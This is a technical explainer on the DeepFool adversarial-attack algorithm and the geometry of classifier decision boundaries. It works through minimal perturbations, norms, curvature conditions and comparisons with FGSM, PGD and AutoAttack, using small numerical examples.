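# DeepFool and the nearest decision boundary: do gradients point along the shortest adversarial path?

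## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the smallest adversarial change

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "horse". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a change too small for a person to notice can switch the label they return. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an algorithm of the same name that estimates how small such a change can be, as a way to measure a classifier's robustness. The algorithm repeatedly replaces the network with a linear approximation and steps to the boundary of that approximation. It returns both a direction and a distance, which depend on the shape of the decision boundary, the surface that separates one class from another.

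### From images to margins

*Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) lists CIFAR-10 as one of three image collections widely used in computer vision. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers, which programs usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. This list is also a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a map, and changing the image moves the point.

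The network turns this point into one score per class, called a logit, and the label is the class with the highest score. Suppose an image has only two grey pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the classifier has two classes. Class A gets the score $4x_1 + 4x_2$ and class B the score $x_1 + 3.8$. For the image (0.8, 0.6) the scores are 5.6 and 4.6, so the label is A.

Only the difference between the scores matters for the label. The margin function F is the score of the current class minus the score of a rival, here

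$$F(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 3.8,$$

which equals 1 at the image (0.8, 0.6). F is positive where A wins, negative where B wins and zero where the two tie. The ties form the decision boundary, in this case the straight line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 3.8$. The point (0.68, 0.44) lies on it, with both scores at 4.48.

A ten-class network has nine margin functions, one for each class other than the current one, and the boundary around a class is made up of pieces, each shared with one neighbouring class. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, define the boundary without using scores: a point belongs to it if every neighbourhood of the point, however small, contains inputs with different labels. They add that for a two-class network with smooth activation functions, the boundary is, with probability 1, a surface with one dimension fewer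 than the input space. For CIFAR-10 images, that surface has 3,071 dimensions, but locally it behaves like the line in the two-pixel example, with an inside, an outside and a perpendicular direction.

The input gradient of F lists how fast F changes with each pixel. In the example it is (3, 4), so raising the first pixel by 0.01 raises F by 0.03, and raising the second by the same amount raises F by 0.04. F grows fastest in the direction of the gradient, so class A's lead shrinks fastest in the opposite direction. (Training uses a different gradient, taken with respect to the network's weights while the image stays fixed.) Because F is linear here, its gradient is (3, 4) at every point. In a neural network the gradient differs from one point to the next, so the direction that lowers F fastest at the input may no longer do so halfway to the boundary.

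### The minimal perturbation and the robustness score

A perturbation is the change added to an image, and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The perturbation (−0.12, −0.16) has an l2 norm of 0.2 and an l-infinity norm of 0.16.

The minimal perturbation is the smallest one, in a stated norm, that alters the label. In the notation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with $\hat{k}(x)$ for the label of x, its length is

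$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) \neq \hat{k}(x).$$

For the two-pixel classifier, the minimal perturbation is the one given above. It moves (0.8, 0.6) to (0.68, 0.44) on the boundary, and moving any further in that direction changes the label to B. Its length is F divided by the length of the gradient, or 1/5. Under the l-infinity norm, the minimal perturbation instead lowers both pixels by 1/7, about 0.143. The minimal perturbation and the nearest boundary point therefore depend on the norm. Many later definitions also require the perturbed image to stay within the valid pixel range. The formula above does not, and adding this requirement can only lengthen the minimal perturbation or leave its length unchanged.

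An l2 length of 0.2 means little until one knows how long the image itself is. The robustness score in the DeepFool paper therefore divides the one by the other and averages over a test set $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\hat{\rho}_{adv} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\|\hat{r}(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

The image (0.8, 0.6) has length 1, so it would contribute 0.2. For real networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported 0.2 for LeNet, a small network, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits; 0.023 for a network on CIFAR-10; and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For GoogLeNet, a change about one five-hundredth as long as the image was enough.

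The hat on $\hat{r}$ marks it as an estimate. The two-pixel problem has an exact solution because the classifier is linear, but Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that the general problem has no closed-form solution. Every search returns a distance at least as large as the true minimum, so a poor search makes a network look more robust than it is. A robustness score from DeepFool is therefore an upper bound on the score that a perfect search would give.

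The size of the minimal perturbation is a distance in pixel values, and it is only loosely related to what people see. In the CIFAR-10 examples of *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), one ship could pass for a car at first glance after a perturbation of l2 length 1.12, but a horse was still clearly a horse after one of length 1.2.

### Reading a cosine in 3,072 dimensions

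Two directions can be compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the directions agree, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In the two-pixel example, the l2 and l-infinity solutions point along (3, 4) and (1, 1), up to sign, so their cosine is 7/(5√2) ≈ 0.99.

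A cosine that looks small in two dimensions can be well above chance in a high-dimensional space. Two random directions in n dimensions have a cosine of typical size 1/√n, which is about 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072). *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the corresponding angle as 88.96 degrees. *Orthogonalising gradients to speed up neural network optimisation* (2022) proposes 4/√n, or about 0.07 for a CIFAR-10 image, as the threshold for a cosine that chance does not explain. A measured cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees. Two lines at that angle would look almost unrelated on paper, but for CIFAR-10 images the cosine is about eleven times the typical chance value.

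A gradient can be much closer to the shortest path than a random direction is and still be a poor guide to the nearest boundary point. If the boundary is flat, a straight path whose cosine with the shortest path is c must go 1/c times as far to cross it. A cosine of 0.9 makes the path about 11 per cent longer than the minimum, and a cosine of 0.2 makes it five times as long. A random direction with a cosine of 0.018 that happens to lead towards the boundary needs about 55 times the minimal distance.

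### Smallest change or fixed budget

Attacks on machine-learned classifiers predate deep learning. Yuan and colleagues credit Dalvi and colleagues with the first treatment, as a game between an adversary and a simple statistical classifier, and Biggio and colleagues with the first gradient-based attacks, some of them on a neural network. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the perturbation of least l2 length that gives an image a chosen wrong label, and approximated it by using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss. Many of the resulting images also fooled networks with different architectures or training data.

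In their comparison with random noise on a small MNIST network, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) caused errors on every training image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused none, and noise at 0.3, about five times the adversarial size, caused errors on 5 per cent. These results fit the geometry of MNIST images, which have 784 pixels. The cosine between a random direction and the shortest path is typically about 1/28, so a random change would need to be roughly 28 times the minimal distance to cross a flat boundary.

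Szegedy and colleagues had posed what is now called the minimum-norm problem. In *AttackBench*, a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) contrast it with the fixed-budget problem, in which the attacker tries to cause the greatest error while changing the image by at most a set amount ε. A minimum-norm attack yields a distance for each image, and evaluators usually report the mean or median. A fixed-budget attack yields a success rate, or its complement, robust accuracy, which is the share of images the network still classifies correctly.

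Distances contain more information than robust accuracy at a single budget. If five correctly classified images have minimal perturbations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, then robust accuracy is 60 per cent at a budget of 0.3 and 20 per cent at 0.6, and the same distances give the accuracy at any other budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget for defended CIFAR-10 networks under the l2 norm, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

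Most of the familiar attacks work with a fixed budget all the same. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

Every pixel value moves by exactly ε in whichever direction increases the loss L. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this single step caused one network to misclassify 89.4 per cent of the images.

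The gradient here is that of the loss, not of F, but the two are closely related. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a formula for its gradient, which implies that with two classes the loss rises fastest in exactly the direction in which F falls fastest. With ten classes, the loss gradient combines the margin gradients for all nine incorrect classes, weighted by their probabilities, so it need not match the gradient of any single margin. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, the loss gradient shrinks towards zero and computers may round it to zero. This is one cause of gradient masking, in which following the gradient fails to find nearby adversarial examples.

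Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller FGSM steps. Whenever a step leaves the allowed region around the original image, PGD moves the result back to the nearest point in that region. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued from experiments with many random starting points that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone.

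PGD can fail because the step size is badly chosen or because the loss gradients vanish, and Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid both problems. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack named FAB that searches for the decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. In tests on more than 50 published models, AutoAttack nearly always gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by over ten percentage points. The public ranking RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its evaluations.

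The main defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Using FGSM examples, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the 89.4 per cent error rate to 17.9 per cent. Mądry and colleagues reformulated the procedure as two nested problems, in which an inner search looks for the perturbation with the highest loss and the outer training adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against PGD, was 46 per cent accurate under their strongest attacks.

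Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions, whereas earlier speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity. Changing each of n inputs by ε, always in the harmful direction, shifts a linear score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and ε of 8/255, the shift is almost 1, although no pixel value changes by more than about 3 per cent of its range. If networks were linear between an image and the boundary, one gradient at the image would give the shortest path exactly, as it does for two pixels, and DeepFool would need only one step.

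Some early observations suggest otherwise. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that had a negative cosine with the loss gradient at the image, and overall agreement with that gradient worsened as the perturbations grew. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called FGSM a coarse approximation of the optimal perturbation. They acknowledged that their own algorithm is greedy and not guaranteed to reach the optimum, though they believed it comes close. Does DeepFool find the boundary point nearest to the input, and if not, how much farther away is the point it finds? Is the gradient at the input directed towards the nearest boundary point?

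## Why the shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle

Under the l2 norm, the minimal perturbation meets the decision boundary at a right angle. This holds for the two-pixel classifier because its boundary is straight, and the shortest path from a point to a straight line is perpendicular to the line. It also holds for the curved boundary of a neural network, but there the right angle is with the boundary at the nearest boundary point. That point is unknown at the start of the search, and the gradient at the input may point in a different direction.

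### The condition and its proof

As a ball centred on the image x grows from radius zero, every image inside it has the same label as x until the ball reaches the boundary. It first touches the boundary at the point nearest to x, where the ball's surface and the boundary have the same tangent plane. The radius to that point is perpendicular to the ball's surface, so it is also perpendicular to the boundary.

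A path that meets the boundary at a slant is never the shortest, because it has a component along the boundary. Sliding the end point back along that component by a small distance s shortens the path by an amount proportional to s. The boundary departs from its tangent plane only by an amount proportional to s², so for small s the path is still shorter after its end point is moved back onto the boundary.

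The algebraic proof uses a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for minimising one quantity while holding another fixed. The label changes only where F reaches zero, so the task is to minimise the length of r subject to F(x + r) = 0. Half the squared length has the same minimum and simpler derivatives. With λ as the multiplier, the function to examine is

$$L(r, \lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|r\|_2^2 + \lambda F(x + r).$$

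At a minimum its derivative with respect to r is zero, which gives

$$r = -\lambda \nabla F(x + r).$$

F stays at zero along the boundary, so its gradient at a boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary. The equation makes r parallel to that gradient. The multiplier equals the length of r divided by the length of the gradient, and the minus sign appears because F decreases from the input to the boundary. The proof requires F to have a non-zero gradient at the end point. In the two-pixel example, the minimal perturbation (−0.12, −0.16) is −0.04 times the gradient (3, 4).

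The unknown r appears on both sides of the equation, since the gradient belongs to the point x + r. Only for an affine classifier, one whose scores are linear functions plus constants, does this not matter. Its gradient is the same vector w everywhere, and the equation has the closed-form solution that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use as their starting point, the orthogonal projection of x onto the boundary:

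$$r = -\frac{F(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

For any other classifier, the condition does not involve the gradient at x. DeepFool uses the gradient at its current point in place of the unknown normal to the boundary.

Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, designed qFool, an attack that uses no gradients, only the labels a system returns. It adds random noise to the image until the label changes, moves back to the boundary, and tries many small random vectors there. Vectors that change the label are weighted +1 and the rest −1. In the weighted average, the components along the boundary cancel, leaving an estimate of the normal. qFool then returns to the original image and searches along that direction. It therefore uses the normal at a boundary point found by chance in place of the normal at the nearest one, which works only if the boundary is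 almost flat between the two. For this, Liu and colleagues rely on earlier work that found little curvature near adversarial examples.

### Perpendicular but not nearest

The nearest boundary point satisfies the equation, but other points can satisfy it too. Take the margin function

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - x_1^2$$

and the input (0, 1), with no limits on the two coordinates. The boundary is a parabola, and the input lies above its lowest point. The gradient at the input is (0, 1), so F falls fastest straight down. That path reaches the boundary at (0, 0) after a distance of 1. The normal there is vertical, so the path meets the boundary at a right angle.

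Yet (0, 0) is not the nearest point. Every boundary point has the form (s, s²), and its squared distance from the input is

$$s^2 + (s^2 - 1)^2 = s^4 - s^2 + 1.$$

The derivative, 4s³ − 2s, is zero at s = 0 and at s = ±0.707. The nearest points are (0.707, 0.5) and (−0.707, 0.5), both at distance 0.866. The displacement from the starting point to the first is (0.707, −0.5), and the gradient of F there is (−1.414, 1), which is −2 times the displacement. All three zeros give paths perpendicular to the boundary, and the longest is the path to s = 0, which runs along the gradient at the starting point.

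The starting direction is 54.7 degrees from the shortest path (a cosine of 0.577), but it leads to a path only 15 per cent longer than the shortest one. With a flat boundary, it would have been 73 per cent longer. The difference is smaller here because the parabola curves round and meets the vertical path early. A path close to the minimum length is therefore only weak evidence that its direction is close to that of the shortest path.

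*The Euclidean distance degree of an algebraic variety* (2013) covers such perpendiculars for curves and surfaces defined by polynomial equations. They meet the curve or surface at points where the distance to a given point is stationary. According to *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019), an ellipse has four such points, but two of them are complex when the given point lies outside a certain curve. For plane curves, this dividing curve is the evolute, which mathematicians knew in the nineteenth century. *Infinite Euclidean Distance Discriminants* (2025) describes its general form, which divides space into regions by how many of the stationary points are real. The parabola's evolute has its lowest point at (0, 0.5). An input below the evolute has one perpendicular path to the boundary, and an input above it, such as (0, 1), has three.

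### How tightly the boundary may curl

The evolute consists of the boundary's centres of curvature, and curvature is what disqualifies (0, 0). Let p be a boundary point at distance d from the input, with a perpendicular path between them. Close to p, any cross-section of a smooth boundary resembles an arc of a circle with some radius R, the radius of curvature. Suppose the centre of that circle lies on the input's side, so that the boundary curls around the input. After a sideways step of length t, the boundary has come closer by about t²/(2R), and the squared distance from the input is

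$$t^2 + \left(d - \frac{t^2}{2R}\right)^2 \approx d^2 + t^2\left(1 - \frac{d}{R}\right).$$

If d is larger than R, the sideways step leads to a nearer point, so p cannot be the nearest. So where the boundary curves around the input, its radius of curvature R must be at least d. Where the centre of curvature lies on the far side, the boundary bulges towards the input and the bracket becomes 1 + d/R, which places no restriction on R.

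At (0, 0), the parabola's radius of curvature is 0.5, with the centre at (0, 0.5). The input is farther away than that, at distance 1, so the point fails. At (0.707, 0.5), the radius is about 2.6 and the input is only 0.866 away, so that point passes.

The same condition in terms of F is that, for every unit vector v along the boundary at p,

$$1 + d \, \frac{v^\top \nabla^2 F(p)\, v}{\|\nabla F(p)\|_2} \ge 0,$$

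where ∇²F is the matrix of second derivatives. For a CIFAR-10 image, v ranges over a space of 3,071 dimensions, and one direction with too tight a curl is enough to rule the point out. The average curvature at a point does not settle the matter, especially as *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* reports curvature of both signs at all the boundary points it examined.

Calling a boundary's curvature "positive" is less clear than stating which side its centre of curvature is on. In *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), a boundary is positively curved if a smaller perturbation along a given direction can cross it than if it were flat, which puts the centre on the input's side. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* describes positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward" towards the input, which could also describe a bulge. Its radius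 condition for positive curvature, however, fits a centre on the input's side. The sign also flips if the two class scores are subtracted in the opposite order.

A boundary point that passes both tests is nearer to the input than its immediate neighbours are, but another part of the boundary may be nearer still. For example, the input (−0.109, 1.077) lies inwards along the normal from the boundary point (0.707, 0.5), at a distance of 1. The path between them is perpendicular to the boundary, and its length is well below the radius of curvature at that point, which is 2.6. But the left arm of the parabola is only 0.82 from the input.

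*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) measures how sharply a boundary bends at p by the radius of the largest ball that fits inside one class's region and touches the boundary at p. The point p is a nearest boundary point exactly when that ball lies on the input's side and has a radius of at least d. At (0.707, 0.5), the largest such ball has a radius of 0.866, because it also touches the left arm. However, checking this condition amounts to showing that no boundary point is closer to the input than p, which is the original problem.

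### Three cosines

Questions about direction come in three versions, which are easy to confuse. Write g for the direction in which F falls fastest at the input, and n for the direction in which it falls fastest at the boundary point where an attack ended. The normal n points out of the current class. Then:

- A is the cosine between g and the shortest displacement. It measures how well the gradient at the input points to the nearest boundary point.
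- B is the cosine between the attack's displacement and n. It measures whether the attack arrived at a right angle.
- C is the cosine between g and n. It measures how far the gradient of F has turned between the input and the attack's end point.

Only B and C are directly measurable, because A requires the true nearest point. If the attack did find that point, its displacement is the shortest one and is parallel to n, so B is 1 and C equals A. If it ended elsewhere, C can mislead in either direction. The parabola, with the input (0, 1), provides examples:

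| Attack ends at | Distance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.707, 0.5) | 0.866 | 0.577 | 1 | 0.577 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.577 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.577 | 0.894 | 0.447 |

An attack that ends at (0, 0) gives perfect values of B and C, even though the gradient at the input is 54.7 degrees off. Attacks that follow the gradient are prone to this error because they tend to end where the gradient pointed.

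Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, use B to check whether DeepFool's perturbations are minimal. DeepFool often overshoots, so they shrink each perturbation until it ends on the boundary before computing the normal. They correctly call the right angle a necessary condition, because on a smooth boundary a value of B below 1 proves that the attack missed the nearest point. They then recast the search as maximising B. But B also reaches its maximum at the end point (0, 0), so a high B does not prove that the attack found the nearest point.

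Very close to the boundary, g and n point in nearly the same direction. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite a proposition to this effect from *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022). For any angle, however small, the gradient at the input and the normal at the nearest boundary point differ by less than that angle if the input is close enough to the boundary. The proposition does not specify how close the input must be, but a bound follows if the gradient of F changes by at most β per unit of distance. For an input at distance d from the boundary, the sine of the angle is then at most βd divided by the length of the gradient at the nearest boundary point, as long as this ratio is below 1. For the parabola, β is 2 and the ratio for the input (0, 1) is exactly 1, so this input is too far from the boundary for the bound to apply.

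### Kinks, corners, ties and pixel limits

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its boundary consists of flat facets that join at kinks. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) notes that the curvature of this boundary is zero or undefined everywhere. The paper's measurements compare gradients a small step apart, which in effect replaces the facets with a smooth surface. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* instead uses networks trained with ELU, a smoother activation, with little loss of accuracy.

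The right-angle condition applies unchanged on a facet, but it is weaker at a kink, where F has no gradient. For F = x₂ + ½|x₁| and the input (0.2, 1), the rival class occupies an upward-pointing wedge whose tip, at (0, 0), is the nearest boundary point. The shortest path is perpendicular to neither side of the wedge. Its direction lies between the two sides' normals, and its cosines with them are 0.96 and 0.79. B can therefore be below 1 at a kink even though the attack has succeeded. The ball criterion still works there because it uses no derivatives.

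For an affine classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the region of the current class as a polyhedron with one potential face per rival class, and the minimal perturbation leads to the closest face. That face need not belong to the class with the second-highest score. A rival that trails by 1 with a margin gradient of length 5 is 0.2 away, while one that trails by 2 with a gradient of length 20 is only 0.1 away. Where two faces cross, three classes tie and the region narrows to an edge. A ball inside the region touches a face before it can reach that edge, so the nearest boundary point is not a three-way tie. The same argument covers curved boundaries, provided the two normals differ. It does not cover an attack that aims for one particular wrong label, because the nearest point of the chosen class's region may lie on an edge where a third class ties with it. The shortest displacement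 is then a combination of two normals.

Ties between nearest points are rare in theory. *The Euclidean distance degree of an algebraic variety* notes that in many cases the closest point is unique except for inputs on a surface of lower dimension. For the parabola, these exceptions are the inputs directly above (0, 0.5), including (0, 1). At (0, 1), A is the same for both nearest points, but the directions to them are 109.5 degrees apart. Moving the input slightly left or right makes one point closer than the other, so the shortest direction can jump even though the image has hardly changed. An attack that settles on the slightly farther point reports almost the right distance but an entirely different direction.

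Limits on pixel values can prevent the shortest permitted path from meeting the boundary at a right angle. For the two-pixel classifier F = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.8 and the image (0, 1), a black pixel next to a white one, the unrestricted solution is (−0.024, −0.032), with length 0.04, but the first pixel cannot go below zero. Clipping this solution gives the image (0, 0.968), where F is still 0.072 and the label has not changed. The shortest permitted change that reaches the boundary darkens only the second pixel, by 0.05, and has a cosine of 0.8 with the normal. In general, each entry of the shortest permitted r equals the corresponding entry of −λ∇F(x + r), cut off where the pixel reaches its limit, and λ has to be larger to make up for the entries cut off.

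This matters more often for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. Most pixels in MNIST digits are at or near the limits of the valid range, and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* found most of the MNIST adversarial examples in a thin region between the decision boundary and the edge of that range. It also sampled random directions within six-dimensional spaces spanned by short adversarial perturbations. For a normally trained MNIST network, 90 per cent of these directions met the decision boundary only outside the valid range. For CIFAR-10, at least 40 per cent of directions stayed within the range for a normally trained network, and at least 60 per cent did for an adversarially trained one.

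### Other norms

Other norms replace the ball with a different shape. Under the l-infinity norm, the set of images within a given distance of the original is a cube, and a growing cube often touches a slanted boundary at one of its corners. The line from the centre to that corner is generally not perpendicular to the boundary.

Hölder's inequality gives the replacement for the right angle. It bounds the sum of products of two vectors' entries by the product of their sizes in two paired norms, lp and lq, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The lq norm is the dual of lp: *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) defines the dual norm of a vector as its largest dot product with any vector of size at most one. To bring an affine F to zero, r must satisfy w · r = −F(x), and therefore

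$$\|r\|_p \ge \frac{F(x)}{\|w\|_q}.$$

For l2 the paired norm is again l2, and equality requires r to be parallel to w. For l-infinity the paired norm is l1, the sum of absolute values, and the solution is

$$r = -\frac{F(x)}{\|w\|_1}\, \mathrm{sign}(w).$$

Under the l∞ norm, the shortest path to the boundary changes every pixel by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, so both pixels fall by 1/7 in the two-pixel example. Under the l1 norm, the shortest path changes only the pixel with the largest weight, so in that example the second pixel falls by 0.25.

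For a curved boundary, the same relation holds at the nearest point, with the gradient of F there in place of w. The l-infinity solution follows the sign of the normal at its own end point, so, as with the l2 solution, computing the direction requires already knowing the end point. FGSM instead uses the sign of the loss gradient at the input. A pixel whose entry in the normal is zero can change by any amount up to the maximum, so the l-infinity solution need not be unique.

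*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) offers indirect evidence that the dual norm matters for real networks. They ran PGD on a ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, but let the attack change only a random subset of the pixel values. If the network were linear, an attack on a tenth of the values would need ten times the budget under the l-infinity norm, because the l1 norm of the usable gradient shrinks to about a tenth. Under l2 it would need only √10 (about 3.2) times the budget. After they rescaled the budgets this way, the success rates for different subset sizes fell on nearly the same curve under each norm. This supports the formula's scaling on average over 10,000 images, but it does not test whether the gradient points the right way for any single image.

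Cosines A and B need adjusting before they apply to l-infinity attacks. Even an optimal l-infinity perturbation has a cosine of only ‖w‖₁/(√n‖w‖₂) with the normal w, where n is the number of pixel values. This is about 0.8 if the entries of w follow a bell curve centered on zero, so an l2 cosine of 0.8 is no evidence that an l-infinity attack missed the nearest point. The perturbation should be compared with the sign of w instead.

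## How DeepFool searches for the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues base each DeepFool step on orthogonal projection, which gives the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary of an affine classifier. The versions for many classes and for other norms differ only in how they compute the step.

### The step and the stopping rule

Write $x^{(0)}$ for the original image and $x^{(i)}$ for the image after i steps. Close to $x^{(i)}$, the margin function is roughly equal to its tangent plane:

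$$F(x^{(i)} + r) \approx F(x^{(i)}) + \nabla F(x^{(i)})^\top r.$$

The right-hand side is an affine classifier whose weights are the gradient at $x^{(i)}$. The shortest r that brings it to zero is the projection, which gives the DeepFool step:

$$r = -\frac{F}{\|\nabla F\|_2^2}\,\nabla F,$$

where F and ∇F stand for their values at the current point $x^{(i)}$. Adding r to the current point gives the next one, $x^{(i+1)}$.

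The step's length is F divided by the length of the gradient, so there is no step size to tune. The step is longer when the lead over the rival class is large and shorter when the gradient is steep.

The algorithm checks the label after each step and stops once the label differs from the original. It then adds up the steps and multiplies the sum by 1.02, because the steps can approach the boundary without crossing it. For the two-pixel classifier, the first step goes from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.68, 0.44), where the two classes tie. Multiplying this step by 1.02 gives the perturbation (−0.1224, −0.1632), which brings F to −0.02 and changes the label to B.

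### Two runs on the parabola

When F is not linear, a step usually misses the boundary. If the graph of F curves downwards along the step, F falls faster than its tangent plane and the step lands beyond the boundary. If the graph curves upwards, the step stops short.

The margin function $F = x_2 - x_1^2$ curves downwards. At the input (1, 3), F is 2 and its gradient is (−2, 1), with a squared length of 5. The step is therefore

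$$-\tfrac{2}{5}\,(-2, 1) = (0.8, -0.4),$$

with length 0.894. It lands at (1.8, 2.6), where F is −0.64. The label has changed, so DeepFool stops after one step. The nearest boundary point is (1.673, 2.799), at a distance of only 0.702. DeepFool's distance is thus 27 per cent too long, or 30 per cent after the stretch. The step had already crossed the boundary after a distance of 0.713, but the algorithm does not go back to look for the crossing.

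Swapping the two classes gives $F = x_1^2 - x_2$, which curves upwards. A run from (2, 1), below the parabola, goes as follows:

| Steps taken | Point | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| 1 | (1.294, 1.176) | 0.498 |
| 2 | (1.127, 1.241) | 0.028 |
| 3 | (1.116, 1.246) | 0.0001 |

F shrinks rapidly but stays positive, and in exact arithmetic it would never reach zero. The stretch solves this problem. Multiplying the sum of the three steps by 1.02 moves the point to (1.099, 1.251), where F is −0.044. This perturbation has length 0.936, while the true distance to the boundary is 0.908. A working program also needs a limit on the number of steps, since a loop that waits for the label to change might never end.

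### Choosing among rival classes

With more than two classes, DeepFool linearises the margin function $F_k$ of every rival k at the current point. The region of the original class then becomes a polyhedron, as it is for an affine classifier:

$$\tilde{P}_i = \bigcap_k \left\{ x : F_k(x^{(i)}) + \nabla F_k(x^{(i)})^\top (x - x^{(i)}) \ge 0 \right\}.$$

The formula in the 2015 paper has $x$ where this one has $x - x^{(i)}$, apparently by mistake. For the two-pixel classifier, the paper's version would put the boundary at $3x_1 + 4x_2 = -1$, outside the range of valid pixels. The mistake does not affect the algorithm, which uses only the distance from the current point to each face.

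DeepFool picks the rival whose face is closest, which is the one with the smallest ratio of score gap to gradient length,

$$l = \arg\min_k \frac{F_k(x^{(i)})}{\|\nabla F_k(x^{(i)})\|_2},$$

and takes the two-class step for $F_l$. It then recomputes every gap and gradient, so the next step may aim at a different rival. Any new label ends the run, even if it belongs to a class that the last step was not aiming at.

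The ratios are exact distances only if the scores are affine, and a wrong distance can make DeepFool choose the wrong rival class. If we add a third class C, with margin $x_2 - 2.2$, to the run from (1, 3), the boundary with C is a horizontal line exactly 0.8 away. The ratio for class B, across the parabola, is 0.894, so DeepFool moves straight down towards C. It returns a perturbation of length 0.816 after the stretch, even though the boundary with B is only 0.702 away.

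Each step needs the gradient of every class score, or ten gradients for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The version in CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, uses only the ten highest-scoring classes by default, so it cannot step toward the nearest piece of the boundary if that piece belongs to any other class. It also stops after 50 steps and clips the result to the valid pixel range.

Implementations also differ in what they linearise. CleverHans uses the logits, while Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, write the algorithm in terms of softmax probabilities, which the network computes from the logits and which sum to 1. Both choices have the same decision boundary, but they do not give the same steps. With two classes, the difference between the probabilities is tanh(F/2), where F is the logit margin. Dividing this by the length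 of its own gradient gives a step of length

$$\frac{\sinh F}{\|\nabla F\|_2} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{F}{\|\nabla F\|_2}.$$

For the two-pixel image, where F is 1, the step grows from 0.2 to 0.235 and overshoots the boundary, which the logit version reaches exactly. When F is 10, the step is about 1,100 times as long as the logit step. So DeepFool distances from the two versions are not comparable, especially for a very confident network.

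DeepFool also needs a rule for images that the network misclassifies from the start. The original algorithm moves such an image away from its wrong label, which may make the classification correct. Wiyatno and colleagues instead stop when the label differs from the true one, so they leave a misclassified image unchanged. The robustness score of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averages over the whole test set, including misclassified images, which made up 31.3 per cent of the ImageNet images for GoogLeNet. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) experimented on smaller image collections in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* and found that misclassified images lie closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified ones, so including them probably lowers the score.

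### Steps in other norms

Hölder's inequality gives the shortest step in any lp norm. With $q = p/(p-1)$, DeepFool chooses the rival with the smallest $F_k / \|\nabla F_k\|_q$ and takes the step

$$r = -\frac{F_l}{\|\nabla F_l\|_q^q}\; |\nabla F_l|^{q-1} \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla F_l),$$

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and all quantities belong to the current point. For p = 2 this is the step already given. For the l-infinity norm, q is 1 and the step is the closed-form affine solution, with the gradient at the current point in place of w. As p approaches 1, the step concentrates on the single pixel value with the largest gradient entry.

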